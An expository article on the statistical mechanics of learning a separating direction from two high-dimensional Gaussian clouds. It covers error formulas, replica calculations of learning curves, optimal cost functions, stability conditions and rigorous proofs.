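# The statistical mechanics of learning from Gaussian clouds: how many examples a simple classifier needs

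## Setting up the task: clouds, directions and learning curves

The statistical mechanics of learning is a branch of theoretical physics that calculates how well a learning method performs on new data after training on a given number of examples. It developed around the study of artificial neural networks in the late 1980s and uses methods from the physics of disordered materials. Statisticians and probabilists now work on it too. Its basic object is the perceptron, a network that computes a sum of its inputs with adjustable weights and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. Engel and Van den Broeck call it the "hydrogen atom" of the field in their textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*.

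Such a calculation needs an assumption about where the data come from. One of the simplest is that each class forms a cloud, a Gaussian distribution of points around a centre, in a space of many dimensions. The learner looks for the direction from one centre to the other. A learning curve shows how its success depends on the number of examples. Some curves improve smoothly from the first example. Others stay at chance until the number of examples passes a sharp threshold, and a few of those then jump.

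### The two-cloud model

Take a space of N dimensions and a unit vector B in it, the separating direction, which the learner does not know. One cloud has its centre at +ρB and the other at −ρB, so the centres lie 2ρ apart. Half of the points, on average, come from each cloud. In every direction perpendicular to B both clouds have mean 0 and width (standard deviation) 1, and along B each has width σ. Buhot and Gordon (1998), in *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, studied the model in this general form. When σ = 1 the clouds are round, and a point is simply

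x = τρB + z,

where τ = ±1 is the label of its cloud and z is noise, with N independent standard normal components.

The noise is much larger than the signal. A point lies about √N from the centre of its own cloud, while the centres stay 2ρ apart however large N is. For ρ = 1 and N = 1000, two points from the same cloud are typically √2000 ≈ 44.72 apart, and two points from opposite clouds √2004 ≈ 44.77. Since the distance varies by about 1 from pair to pair, it is almost useless for telling whether two points come from the same cloud. The classes differ only along B, and the learner has to pool many examples to find it.

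Other papers use different notation for the same model. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, write the separation ρ as 1/σ. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, write it as 1/√Δ and use ρ for the share of points in one of the clouds.

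### From overlap to error

Suppose the learner's estimate of the direction is a vector J, also of length 1. The learner classifies a new point x by the sign of the projection J·x. We want to know how often this classification is wrong.

It errs when J·x and the label τ have opposite signs, that is, when τ J·x is negative. For round clouds

τ J·x = ρ (J·B) + τ (J·z).

The first term contains the overlap R = J·B, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction. The second is a standard normal variable: the projection of round Gaussian noise onto any unit vector has variance 1, and a change of sign makes no difference to it. The argument does require the new noise z to be independent of J, and it is, because J came from the training examples alone. So the error is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −ρR:

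error = Φ(−ρR),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Mignacco and colleagues derive a more general version by the same steps, with an offset in the classifier for clouds of unequal size.

The formula does not contain the dimension N, and it depends on the learning method only through R. It is exact for any given J at any N; large N matters only for predicting R. If the clouds are not round, the noise along J has variance 1 − R² + σ²R² instead of 1, and the error becomes Φ(−ρR/√(1 − R² + σ²R²)).

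Setting R = 1 gives the floor error, which is Φ(−ρ) for round clouds. Knowing the centres does not remove this error, because the clouds overlap and some points fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. Lelarge and Miolane call it the oracle risk. At ρ = 1, the floor error is Φ(−1) = 15.9%, while an estimate at 45° to the true direction has R = 0.707 and an error of Φ(−0.707) = 24.0%.

| Overlap R | Error at ρ = 1 | Error at ρ = 2 |
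|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.707 | 24.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 1 (floor) | 15.9% | 2.3% |

At ρ = 1, an estimate that is 45° off achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement, 26 of 34 percentage points. To interpret a learning curve, readers therefore need to know whether it plots the overlap or the error, and how far the error is from its floor, because an error of 18% is nearly perfect at ρ = 1 but poor at ρ = 2.

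### Why examples and dimensions grow together

The remaining task is to predict R from the number of examples P. If P grows without limit while N stays fixed, any sensible method finds B, and only the endpoint of the learning curve is left. R goes to 0 when N grows and P stays fixed, because there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. The interesting range lies between these two limits.

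A rough calculation shows where. A learner that has the labels can multiply each example by its label and add up the results. The P signals all point along B, so their sum has length ρP. The P noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so their sum has a length of only about √(PN). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about ρ√(P/N), which depends on P and N only through α = P/N, the number of examples per dimension. For this reason, physicists let N and P go to infinity with α fixed, and a learning curve is R, or the error, as a function of α. At ρ = 1 and α = 1, signal and noise have equal length and are almost perpendicular, which puts J at 45° to B. This gives the 24.0% error above, and Lelarge and Miolane's formula gives the same value for the best possible method with all labels at this point.

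The limit also removes most of the randomness in R, which comes from the random choice of training set. This randomness is noticeable in small problems. Engel and Van den Broeck describe a perceptron with only 20 inputs that learns from examples which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. Its error depends on the training set, so they average over 1,000 training sets to draw a smooth curve. In a large system, many components each contribute a little to R, and their fluctuations largely cancel. For the adding-up method at ρ = 1 and α = 1, the standard deviation of R across training sets is about 0.43/√N. The error is then 24.0%, give or take 1.3 percentage points with 100 dimensions and 0.13 with 10,000.

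Physicists call a quantity of this kind self-averaging. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) defines a self-averaging quantity as one whose fluctuations between random instances vanish as N grows. The estimate J itself still depends on the particular training set, even when N is large. Two learners with separate training sets, each at 45° to B, end up about 60° from each other because their errors point in unrelated directions, but they misclassify the same fraction of new points.

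Buhot and Gordon assume that large systems are self-averaging, as physicists usually do. Mignacco and colleagues proved this for classifiers that minimise a convex loss on two labelled round clouds, showing that the length of the weight vector and its overlap with the true direction converge to fixed numbers.

A learning curve describes the typical case, meaning that it holds for almost every training set when N is large. An unusual training set could in principle turn J backwards, but at ρ = 1 and P = 100 the chance that adding up labelled examples gives a negative overlap is below 10⁻²³. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves guarantees for learning, more often looks for bounds that hold in the worst case, including for the least favourable distribution of data. *Noise robustness in multilayer neural networks* (Copelli, Eichhorn and colleagues, 1997) presents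 the two approaches as complementary. A worst-case bound applies to data of any shape, but it can easily miss a threshold or a jump that the typical-case curve shows by assuming Gaussian clouds.

### Which labels the learner has

Learning curves for the same clouds of points differ a great deal depending on where the labels come from and what the learner knows about them.

A learner that has all the labels can multiply each point by its label, which merges the two clouds into one centred at +ρB. The average of the merged points leans towards B, so the overlap rises as soon as α is above zero, as Buhot and Gordon (1999) point out in *Detection of two Gaussian clusters*.

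Without labels, that average is useless because the two clouds balance around the origin, and B and −B describe the data equally well. The learner has to use the spread or finer shape of the data, and below a critical α no method learns anything about B. The measure of success must also change, because unlabelled points don't show which cloud is called +1, and a simple count of errors would stay at 50% however many examples there were. Buhot and Gordon use the absolute value |J·B| as the overlap, and Lelarge and Miolane count errors under whichever naming of the clouds gives fewer. The curve with all labels is always an upper limit on the best overlap without them, since a learner can ignore labels it has.

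In practice, labels are often expensive, and a data set has only a few of them. Lelarge and Miolane model this by revealing each label with probability η, so the task is fully labelled at η = 1 and unlabelled at η = 0. For any fixed η above zero, the number of labelled points grows with N, so when N is large there are enough labels to tell which cloud is which. Lelarge and Miolane show that the best error as η approaches zero matches the error of the unlabelled task in its repaired form.

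In the teacher–student set-up of Engel and Van den Broeck, a fixed vector T, the teacher, labels each input by the side of a hyperplane on which it falls, rather than by the cloud it came from, and the student tries to recover T. The inputs may still come in clouds. Marangi, Biehl and Solla (1995), in *Supervised learning from clustered input examples*, drew inputs from two clouds, labelled them with a separate linear rule, and found that the student generalises better as the clouds move apart. Neither the formula Φ(−ρR) nor the error floor applies to such tasks, because a perfect student of a noiseless linear rule makes no errors, whereas even the true direction B gets 15.9% of labels wrong when they record cloud membership at ρ = 1. So before using a published curve one has to check which kind of label it assumes. The phrase *Gaussian mixture* in a title is not enough to tell. For example,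 *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) proves formulas for inputs drawn from clouds, but names the source of the labels as the key difference from an earlier theorem, in which the labels recorded cloud membership.

### From neural networks to proofs

The field began with the question of how many random input–output pairs a perceptron with N weights can store. Thomas Cover used geometry to find the answer, 2N, in 1965. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the same result with a method that also applied to many other problems. As Advani and colleagues explain, Gardner treated the weights as the fluctuating parts of a physical system and the training examples as its frozen disorder. This let researchers study learning with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique for averaging over random disorder.

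Learning curves followed within a couple of years. *Learning from examples in a single-layer neural network* (1990) calculated the error of a network that classifies inputs by their distance from a set of prototypes, a forerunner of the cloud tasks. The same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung showed in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that a perceptron with discrete weights may jump to perfect generalisation, whereas with continuous weights its error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

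Learning from Gaussian clouds became a separate subject between 1993 and 1998. Michael Biehl and Andreas Mietzner analysed unlabelled clouds in 1993. Barkai, Seung and Sompolinsky studied classification with any number K of clouds in *Scaling laws in learning of classification tasks*, also in 1993. Timothy Watkin and Jean-Pierre Nadal derived optimal learning for two round clouds in 1994, and Buhot and Gordon credit them with the name "retarded learning" for the flat start of the learning curve for unlabelled examples. Peter Reimann and Christian Van den Broeck treated more general distributions in 1996. Buhot and Gordon then let the width σ vary and mapped the jumps that narrow clouds produce.

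All of this relied on the replica method. Mathematicians had confirmed some of Gardner's formulas for random labels, but the proofs for unlabelled clouds came from work on a related problem, recovering a rank-one matrix from noise. If P unlabelled points are the rows of a table, the entry in row j and column k is ρτⱼBₖ plus noise. Without the noise, each entry is a product of one number for the row and one for the column, so the table is a rank-one matrix, and recovering it reveals the clouds. *Mutual information for symmetric rank-one matrix estimation* (Lesieur, Zdeborová and colleagues, 2016) proved the replica formula for the symmetric version of this problem, and *Fundamental limits of symmetric low-rank matrix estimation* (2016) gave a second proof that also covers higher ranks. Later work building on these proofs determined the exact thresholds for two clouds, and Lelarge and Miolane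 extended the analysis to partly labelled data.

For labelled clouds, Mignacco and colleagues instead derived their equations using comparison inequalities for Gaussian processes. They note that the replica method gives the same equations. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) gives exact formulas for K labelled clouds.

The theory is incomplete even for two clouds. In *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026) study a perceptron that samples its weights at random, favouring those with low loss on two labelled clouds, rather than simply minimising the loss. They prove an upper and a lower bound on the quantity that determines the training loss and the error on new points. The bounds differ only in the order of optimisation over two parameters. They coincide numerically in several common settings,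 but this has not yet been proved under general conditions.

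## Calculating a learning curve with the replica method

The signal-to-noise estimate for labelled clouds was easy because that learner only adds up its examples. Most methods minimise a loss function instead, and the direction they find depends on all the examples at once, with no explicit formula. The replica method predicts the overlap R without finding the direction. Buhot and Gordon did the replica calculation for data with one special direction, which covers both labelled and unlabelled clouds. Advani and colleagues give the general recipe.

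### From a cost to a free energy

The learner picks the unit vector J that minimises

E(J) = Σ V(J·x),

where the sum runs over the P training examples and V is a function of a single number, the projection of an example onto J. If the learner has labels, x stands for the example already multiplied by its label, so the data form one merged cloud centred at +ρB. The choice of V fixes the method. V(γ) = −γ rewards large projections and leads to the averaging rule, also known as the Hebb rule, which averages the labelled examples. V(γ) = −γ² finds the direction of largest variance. A V that equals 1 for negative γ and 0 otherwise counts training errors.

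Physicists treat E as the energy of a physical system whose state is J. At temperature 1/β, each direction has a probability proportional to exp(−βE(J)). The normalising constant is the partition function Z, and its logarithm gives the free energy F:

Z = ∫ dJ exp(−βE(J)), F = −(1/β) ln Z.

At β = 0, all directions contribute equally to Z. As β grows, a larger share of Z comes from directions with low E, and F approaches the minimum of E.

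F depends on the training set, but F/N is self-averaging, so its average over training sets is also its typical value. We average ln Z rather than Z because rare training sets can dominate the average of Z. Suppose Z is e^N for nearly all training sets but e^(3N) for a fraction e^(−N) of them. The average of Z is then about e^(2N), which is far from its value for any training set. The average of ln Z is very close to N, its typical value.

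### Averaging the logarithm with replicas

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard, while averaging a whole-number power of Z is fairly easy. The replica method connects the two through the identity

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies of the learner, the replicas J₁, …, Jₙ, which all face the same training set. The examples are independent, so the average over training sets is

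average of Zⁿ = ∫ dJ₁ … dJₙ ⟨exp(−β Σₐ V(Jₐ·x))⟩^P,

where the angle brackets denote an average over one random example x.

That average involves only the n projections Jₐ·x. Since x is standard Gaussian in every direction except B, the joint distribution of the projections depends only on the overlaps Rₐ = Jₐ·B and q_ab = Jₐ·J_b. This reduces the integral over nN variables to an integral over a few overlaps. The replicas are independent for a fixed training set, but averaging over training sets couples them, because directions that fit the same examples tend to be similar.

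We also need the volume of the sets of directions that have given overlaps. It is proportional to exp{(N/2) ln det(q_ab − RₐR_b)}, which is largest when the replicas are unrelated. The whole integrand is therefore the exponential of N times a function of the overlaps, and for large N only the overlaps that maximise this function matter. The cost favours replicas that agree with each other, while the volume favours replicas that spread out.

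### Replica symmetry and zero temperature

The exponent still contains a table of overlaps whose size is n by n, and n has to go to zero. The simplest way forward is to assume replica symmetry, which means that all the Rₐ equal one number R and all the q_ab with a ≠ b equal one number q. To first order in n, the logarithm of the determinant is then

n [ln(1 − q) + (q − R²)/(1 − q)],

and we can divide by n and take the limit. The cost contributes α times the average logarithm of a partition function for a single number γ, the projection of one example. One oddity is that the number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, is negative when n lies between 0 and 1, so a maximum over q can turn into a minimum. In practice one looks for points where the derivatives vanish.

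Replica symmetry simplifies the calculation, but it is also an assumption about the learning problem. Advani and colleagues show that the fraction of off-diagonal entries q_ab with a given value equals the probability that two directions, drawn independently for the same training set, have that overlap. Under replica symmetry, all such pairs have the same overlap, as they would if the low-cost directions formed a single valley. For unlabelled clouds and a cost with V(γ) = V(−γ), J and −J have the same cost, so we restrict J to one half of the sphere before applying the assumption.

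The last step is to let β go to infinity, so that only the minimum of E counts. If the minimum is unique, two draws come ever closer together and q approaches 1, while c = β(1 − q) stays finite. (When many directions reach the minimum, as for a perceptron that stores fewer than 2N random labels, q stays below 1 and this limit does not apply.) The free energy per dimension is then

f(R, c) = −(1 − R²)/(2c) + (α/c) ⟨min over γ of [cV(γ) + (γ − t)²/2]⟩.

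### The two equations for R and c

Advani and colleagues explain the inner minimisation by leaving out one example. The learner first trains on the other P − 1 examples, and t is the projection of the omitted example onto the resulting direction. Since the learner has not seen this example, t is distributed like the projection of any new example. When the learner trains again with the example included, the example's projection moves from t to γ(t), the value that minimises cV(γ) + (γ − t)²/2. The term cV(γ) favours a projection with a lower cost for this example. The quadratic term penalises moving away from t, because the old direction was already the best one for all the other examples. When c is large, the direction changes easily.

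Setting the derivatives of f with respect to c and R to zero gives the two equations that determine the learning curve. Buhot and Gordon number them 14a and 14b:

1 − R² = α ⟨(γ(t) − t)²⟩

R√(1 − R²) = α ⟨(γ(t) − t) z⟩.

Here z is the projection of the new example x onto the direction in which J would have to turn to reach B, so B·x = Rt + √(1 − R²) z.

The top equation accounts for noise. Each training example pulls on J with strength γ(t) − t, mostly in a random direction, and the squares of these pulls must add up to 1 − R², the squared length of the part of J perpendicular to B. The bottom equation accounts for signal. The average of (γ(t) − t)z is positive when the examples that pull harder tend to lie on the side towards B, and this keeps the overlap positive. The parameter c enters both equations through γ(t).

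To calculate the averages, Buhot and Gordon write them as integrals,

⟨…⟩ = ∫Dt ∫Dz w(Rt + √(1 − R²) z) …,

where Dt and Dz are standard normal weights and w(λ) is the density of the data along B divided by the standard normal density. (Their notation for w is exp(−V*).) A merged round cloud has w(λ) = exp(ρλ − ρ²/2), and two unlabelled round clouds have w(λ) = exp(−ρ²/2) cosh(ρλ). A different data distribution along B changes w and nothing else.

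### A worked case: the averaging rule

With V(γ) = −γ and labelled clouds, everything can be done by hand. The expression −cγ + (γ − t)²/2 has its minimum at γ = t + c, so every example pulls with the same strength c. The noise equation becomes

1 − R² = αc².

For the signal equation we need the average of z. The merged cloud has its centre at ρB, and the component of B along the z direction is √(1 − R²), so the average is ρ√(1 − R²). After cancelling the square root on both sides we have

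R = αcρ.

Squaring this and inserting c² = (1 − R²)/α gives R² = αρ²(1 − R²), or

R² = αρ²/(1 + αρ²).

Direct averaging gives the same result without replicas. The minimum of E(J) = −J·S, where S is the sum of the labelled examples, lies at J = S/|S|. As estimated earlier, S consists of a signal of length ρP along B and almost perpendicular noise of length about √(PN), so

R² = P²ρ²/(P²ρ² + PN) = αρ²/(1 + αρ²).

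The cloud width σ does not appear in either calculation because it affects the noise in only one of the N directions, and this effect is negligible when N is large.

We can check c in the same way. The replica equations give c = 1/√(α(1 + αρ²)), which equals N/|S|. Each example's squared length is close to N, so including it in the sum raises its own projection by this amount. At ρ = 1 and α = 1, the average projection is 0.71 for new examples and 1.41 for training examples, so the rule misclassifies 24.0% of new examples but only 7.9% of its training examples. The calculation gives the error on new examples from the distribution of t, and it also gives the training error from the distribution of γ(t).

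### The best achievable overlap and the cost that reaches it

Instead of working out one V after another, we can ask which V gives the largest R. Buhot and Gordon maximise R over all functions V at fixed α. There is a short way to see their result. Let m(t) be the average of z among new examples whose projection is t. The signal equation contains the average of the pull γ(t) − t times m(t), and the noise equation fixes the average squared pull. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any solution must satisfy

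R² ≤ α ⟨m(t)²⟩,

with equality only if the pull is proportional to m(t). The best overlap therefore satisfies α = R²/⟨m(t)²⟩. Written as integrals, this is Buhot and Gordon's equation 17:

α = R² / ∫Dt { [∫Dz z w(λ)]² / ∫Dz w(λ) }, with λ = Rt + √(1 − R²) z.

The formula gives α as a function of R, so one chooses values of R, calculates α for each and plots the results with α on the horizontal axis.

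We can derive the best cost function V from the best pull, γ(t) − t = (√(1 − R²)/R) m(t). Multiplying V by a constant does not move its minimum, so we can set c = 1. The slope of V at γ(t) is then minus the pull, and integrating this slope over γ gives V.

For labelled round clouds, m(t) is constant at ρ√(1 − R²). The pull is therefore constant and V is a straight line, so the averaging rule is the best method. Equation 17 also reproduces R² = αρ²/(1 + αρ²). If the clouds are labelled but not round, m(t) varies with t and the averaging rule does not reach the best overlap.

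For two unlabelled round clouds the best pull is

γ(t) − t = ρ ((1 − R²)/R) tanh(ρRt).

The factor tanh(ρRt) is the expected label of a point whose projection is t. The best method thus resembles the averaging rule, but it replaces each missing label with a guess and gives uncertain guesses less weight. The best cost function changes with α because the guesses become more certain as R grows. With few examples, R is small and a projection carries little information about which cloud a point came from. At ρ = 2 and R = 0.2, a point with t = 1 has an expected label of only 0.38. At R = 0.9 its expected label is 0.95, so the learner can treat the point almost as if it were labelled. The pull is nearly proportional to t when R is small, as it is for a quadratic cost, and close to a constant with the sign of t when R is large.

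The learner must know ρ, σ and the best value of R at the current α to construct this cost function, so it is mainly a benchmark. Buhot and Gordon calculated how cost functions built for one value of α perform at others. Each function's learning curve touches the optimal curve at the α it was built for.

Bayesian statistics also leads to equation 17. Gibbs learning, which draws a direction at random from the posterior distribution, is the case β = 1 with V(γ) = −ln w(γ). For a learner that knows the form of the data distribution, the true B is statistically equivalent to another draw from the posterior. Two draws therefore have the same overlap, R_G, with each other as each has with B. Averaging many draws and rescaling the result to length 1 raises the overlap with B from R_G to √R_G, for example from 0.5 to 0.71. Van den Broeck and Reimann showed that √R_G satisfies equation 17. If the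 equation has only one solution at a given α, the best cost function and the Bayesian average do equally well.

### How the calculation fails, and how the failure shows

The equations can have more than one solution at the same α. For a fixed cost V, f at a solution equals α⟨V(γ(t))⟩, the cost per dimension, and one keeps the solution with the lowest value. This comparison does not work for equation 17, because each point on that curve belongs to a different cost function, measured in arbitrary units. Choosing between several roots of equation 17 therefore needs a separate argument.

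For unlabelled clouds that are narrow enough, equation 17 has three roots over a range of α, and along the middle one the overlap falls as α increases. A best overlap that gets worse with more data makes no sense, because a learner can always throw examples away. The branch with negative slope also violates replica symmetry, as a stability test shows. The test is

α ⟨(γ′(t) − 1)²⟩ < 1,

where γ′ is the derivative of γ(t). It comes from the second derivatives of the exponent with respect to the overlaps q_ab. If the test fails, the replica-symmetric point is unstable against small differences between the q_ab, and some other arrangement of overlaps takes over. Physicists know the test as the de Almeida–Thouless or replicon condition, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) works through these derivatives for a related problem, following Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook. Along the optimal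 curve, Buhot and Gordon found that

1 − α ⟨(γ′(t) − 1)²⟩ = (R²(1 − R²)/α) dα/d(R²).

The left side is positive exactly when the test holds, and the right side is positive exactly when the curve rises. Looking at the slope is therefore enough for the best cost function, but any other cost function requires calculating the average.

This is usually easy, because differentiating the condition for the inner minimum gives γ′ − 1 = −cV″/(1 + cV″). The averaging rule has V″ = 0, so it passes at every α. A rule can fail when V curves downwards so strongly that cV″ gets close to −1. Once cV″ falls below −1, cV(γ) + (γ − t)²/2 can have two minima, and γ(t) jumps from one to the other as t changes.

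The replica-symmetric formula is wrong for the cost function that counts training errors, which may seem the most natural choice, when no direction classifies all the examples correctly. An example with t between −√(2c) and 0 moves up to γ = 0, because a small adjustment removes a whole error. An example with t below −√(2c) stays where it is, because the adjustment needed is too large to justify removing one error. The function γ(t) therefore jumps at t = −√(2c), so the average of its squared derivative is infinite and the test fails.

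When the test fails, the cost usually has many separate valleys. In *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization under Multi-Index Model*, Montanari and Zhou (2026) study such costs for Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on a few hidden directions. Their replica calculation replaces the single overlap q of replica symmetry with a distribution of overlaps, and the resulting formula for the lowest cost involves an unknown function and a differential equation. Fast algorithms may be unable to find the true minimum of such a cost, so Montanari and Zhou also calculate the training and test errors of a particular fast algorithm, which they expect to be the best of its kind. In simulations with 100 dimensions, ordinary gradient descent came close to these predictions.

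A solution that passes the test can still be wrong, since the test only detects instability against small changes and a quite different arrangement of overlaps could have a lower free energy. Buhot and Gordon found further solutions for their own curves with a smaller R, a slightly higher free energy and unstable replica symmetry, and they could not rule out states of lower energy in which the symmetry is broken. The risk is smaller for convex costs, which have no separate valleys. According to *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026), there is no known convex problem in this limit for which replica symmetry gives wrong predictions.

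### Which steps are heuristic, and how mathematicians have replaced them

For whole numbers n, the average over examples and the reduction to overlaps are ordinary mathematics. The weak point is the next step, where the calculation takes a formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on and uses it near n = 0. Montanari and Zhou single this out as the critical step. Values at whole numbers do not determine a function in between. For example, adding sin(πn) to the formula leaves its value at every whole number unchanged but changes the slope at n = 0, the quantity we want, by π. The calculation also takes N to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity for ln Z requires the opposite order. Replica symmetry is a further assumption.

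Mathematicians have since derived many of the same formulas without replicas. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes four main tools.

Approximate message passing is an iterative algorithm similar to gradient descent. A correction term in each step keeps the error of the estimate Gaussian, so a simple recursion predicts the overlap after every step. If the algorithm converges to the minimum of the cost function, the recursion gives the overlap at that minimum. *Asymptotic Errors for Teacher-Student Convex Generalized Linear Models* (2020) used this approach to prove a replica formula for convex cost functions and a broad class of data matrices, and found excellent agreement between the formula and simulations of moderate size.

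Gaussian comparison inequalities replace the P × N table of random data with two random vectors, which leaves a minimisation over a few numbers. This simpler problem gives the exact answer for convex costs, but only a lower bound on the minimum for other costs. Mignacco and colleagues used this tool for labelled clouds. *Deriving Approximate Message Passing from the Convex Gaussian Min-Max Theorem* (2026) obtains the approximate message passing algorithm from the comparison theorem, even though one method follows an algorithm step by step and the other compares two static problems.

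Leave-one-out arguments make the step from t to γ(t) rigorous. They remove one example or one dimension and show that the solution barely changes, which again requires convexity. The interpolation method gradually transforms the learning problem into a simpler one and tracks ln Z along the way. Maleki and colleagues note that, in its current form, it works when the learner knows the correct form of the data distribution. It is therefore better suited to Bayes-optimal curves than to an arbitrary cost. An earlier paper on optimal learning, *Retarded Learning*, used a different approach to derive exact upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn a hidden direction, a problem that physicists had analysed with replicas.

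Non-convex costs remain the hard case, but Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*, proved that the replica-symmetric formula is correct for many of them, provided that γ(t) has no jumps and the stability test holds. They bound the minimum cost from below with a Gaussian comparison, then use a message-passing algorithm to show that some direction reaches this bound. The stability test is the condition for the algorithm to converge. The algorithm starts from a point constructed with the help of the true direction, so the proof locates the minimum but does not show that a learner can find it. The proof also assumes a single round Gaussian cloud of inputs with labels from a teacher, so it does not cover the costs that Buhot and Gordon constructed for unlabelled clouds.

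Montanari and Zhou's more general formula, which allows for broken replica symmetry, is still a conjecture for most values of α. They show that the solution becomes replica-symmetric when α is large enough, and the formula then follows from existing theorems under some technical conditions.

Jumps in γ(t) cause a separate difficulty for proofs based on message passing. The correction term depends on the average derivative of γ(t), and the usual calculation leaves out the contribution of the jumps. Liu, Adhikari and Pandit (2026), in *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators*, add this contribution and prove that the recursion then describes the algorithm correctly. Their algorithm can settle only at stationary points of the cost. The replica formula describes the global minimum, and showing that such a point is the global minimum needs a separate proof.

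## Labelled clouds: how the error falls as examples are added

When every example carries its label, the averaging rule reaches the overlap R² = αρ²/(1 + αρ²). Inserting this into the error formula for round clouds, Φ(−ρR), gives the learning curve of the labelled task:

error = Φ(−ρ²√α / √(1 + αρ²)).

| α | R at ρ = 1 | Error at ρ = 1 | R at ρ = 0.5 | Error at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.302 | 38.2% | 0.156 | 46.9% |
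| 0.25 | 0.447 | 32.7% | 0.243 | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 24.0% | 0.447 | 41.2% |
| 4 | 0.894 | 18.6% | 0.707 | 36.2% |
| 16 | 0.970 | 16.6% | 0.894 | 32.7% |
| 64 | 0.992 | 16.1% | 0.970 | 31.4% |
| ∞ (floor) | 1 | 15.9% | 1 | 30.9% |

The overlap depends on α and ρ only through αρ², so halving ρ quadruples the number of examples needed for a given R. A smaller ρ also means that the same overlap reduces the error by less.

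With ρ = 0.5, α = 16 and N = 1,000 dimensions, the training set has 16,000 labelled examples, about 8,000 from each cloud. The estimate lies 27° from B and misclassifies 32.7% of new points. The lowest possible error is 30.9%, so the rule has made 90% of the possible improvement over guessing. The error varies by about 0.1 percentage points between training sets of this size.

Close to the floor the returns are small. For large α the overlap is about 1 − 1/(2αρ²), and the error exceeds its floor by about

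φ(ρ)/(2ρα),

where φ is the standard normal density. Doubling the number of examples therefore halves the remaining excess. In 1,000 dimensions, getting within one percentage point of the floor takes about 12,000 examples at ρ = 1 and 33,000 at ρ = 0.5.

### Why the first examples already help

When α is small, R ≈ ρ√α and the error is about 1/2 − ρ²√(α/2π). The square root makes the error curve infinitely steep at α = 0. At ρ = 1 and N = 1,000, ten labelled examples typically reduce the error from 50% to about 46%, even though they span at most ten of the 1,000 dimensions.

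Buhot and Gordon show that the best overlap starts to rise at α = 0 if and only if the data have a non-zero mean along B. This follows from their equation 17, α = R²/⟨m(t)²⟩. When R is close to zero, J is nearly perpendicular to B, so the projection t carries almost no information about z, the component towards B. Then m(t), the average of z at a given t, is the mean of the data along B. The equation becomes R ≈ (mean along B) × √α, where the mean is ρ for labelled examples and zero for unlabelled ones.

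### Why averaging is optimal for two round clouds of equal size

In the replica calculation, the averaging rule reaches the best possible overlap for round clouds. The same result follows directly from Bayes' rule for any N and P.

Suppose the learner knows that the clouds are round, equally likely and centred at ±ρB, but has no prior information about the direction B. Let S be the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. For a candidate direction b, the probability density of one of these products, x, is proportional to exp(ρ b·x), because the other factors don't depend on b. The density of the whole training set is therefore proportional to exp(ρ b·S), so S contains all the information in the data about B.

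When a new point x arrives, the evidence for direction b becomes exp(ρ b·(S + x)) if x has label +1 and exp(ρ b·(S − x)) if x has label −1. To compare the two labels, the learner averages each expression over all directions b. The average of exp(ρ b·v) over the sphere depends only on the length of v and grows with it. So +1 is the more probable label exactly when S + x is longer than S − x, which happens when S·x is positive. This is the averaging rule, and the learner can apply it without knowing ρ. Lelarge and Miolane obtain the same optimality result in the limit of large N, as a special case of their theorem on partly labelled data.

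The argument assumes that the midpoint between the clouds is known. If it isn't, the learner can compute the average of each class and assign a new point to the class whose average is nearer. In the limit, this doesn't increase the error if both classes have the same number of examples. If one class has fewer, its average is noisier, and in many dimensions that noise moves the average further from almost every new point, so the learner assigns too many points to the larger class.

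Wang and Jiang calculated the size of this bias in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017). At ρ = 1 and α = 1, with 80% of the training examples from one cloud, their formula gives an error of 11.3% on new points from that cloud and 48.4% on points from the other. Shifting the decision threshold by a known amount removes the bias and brings both errors to 26.6%. This is still above the 24.0% for balanced classes, because the smaller class's average remains noisier.

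### Narrow and wide clouds

When σ ≠ 1, the centre of the merged cloud still lies along B, but B is also the only direction in which the cloud has an unusual width. This width gives the learner a second clue to B, which the averaging rule does not use.

How much can a method gain from the second clue? Equation 17 answers this once we have m(t). The merged cloud is a single Gaussian, so t and z are jointly Gaussian, with

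mean of t = ρR, variance of t = D = 1 − R²(1 − σ²),

mean of z = ρ√(1 − R²), covariance of t and z = −R√(1 − R²)(1 − σ²).

For jointly Gaussian variables, the average of one given the other is a straight line:

m(t) = √(1 − R²) [ρ − R(1 − σ²)(t − ρR)/D].

Squaring this and averaging over t removes the cross term, and the average of (t − ρR)² is D. Equation 17 becomes

α = R² / {(1 − R²) [ρ² + R²(1 − σ²)²/(1 − R²(1 − σ²))]}.

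This is the easiest form for plotting, since one can choose R and read off α. It is also a quadratic equation in R², so we can solve it. With v = ρ² + σ², the mean square of the data along B, the root between 0 and 1 is

R² = [1 − α(1 − 2v + σ²v) − √Q] / [2(1 − σ²)(1 − α(1 − v))],

Q = [1 − α(1 − 2σ² + σ²v)]² + 4αρ²σ².

This is the optimal supervised curve of Buhot and Gordon. At σ = 1 the solved form is 0/0, but the formula for α is still well defined and reduces to the averaging curve.

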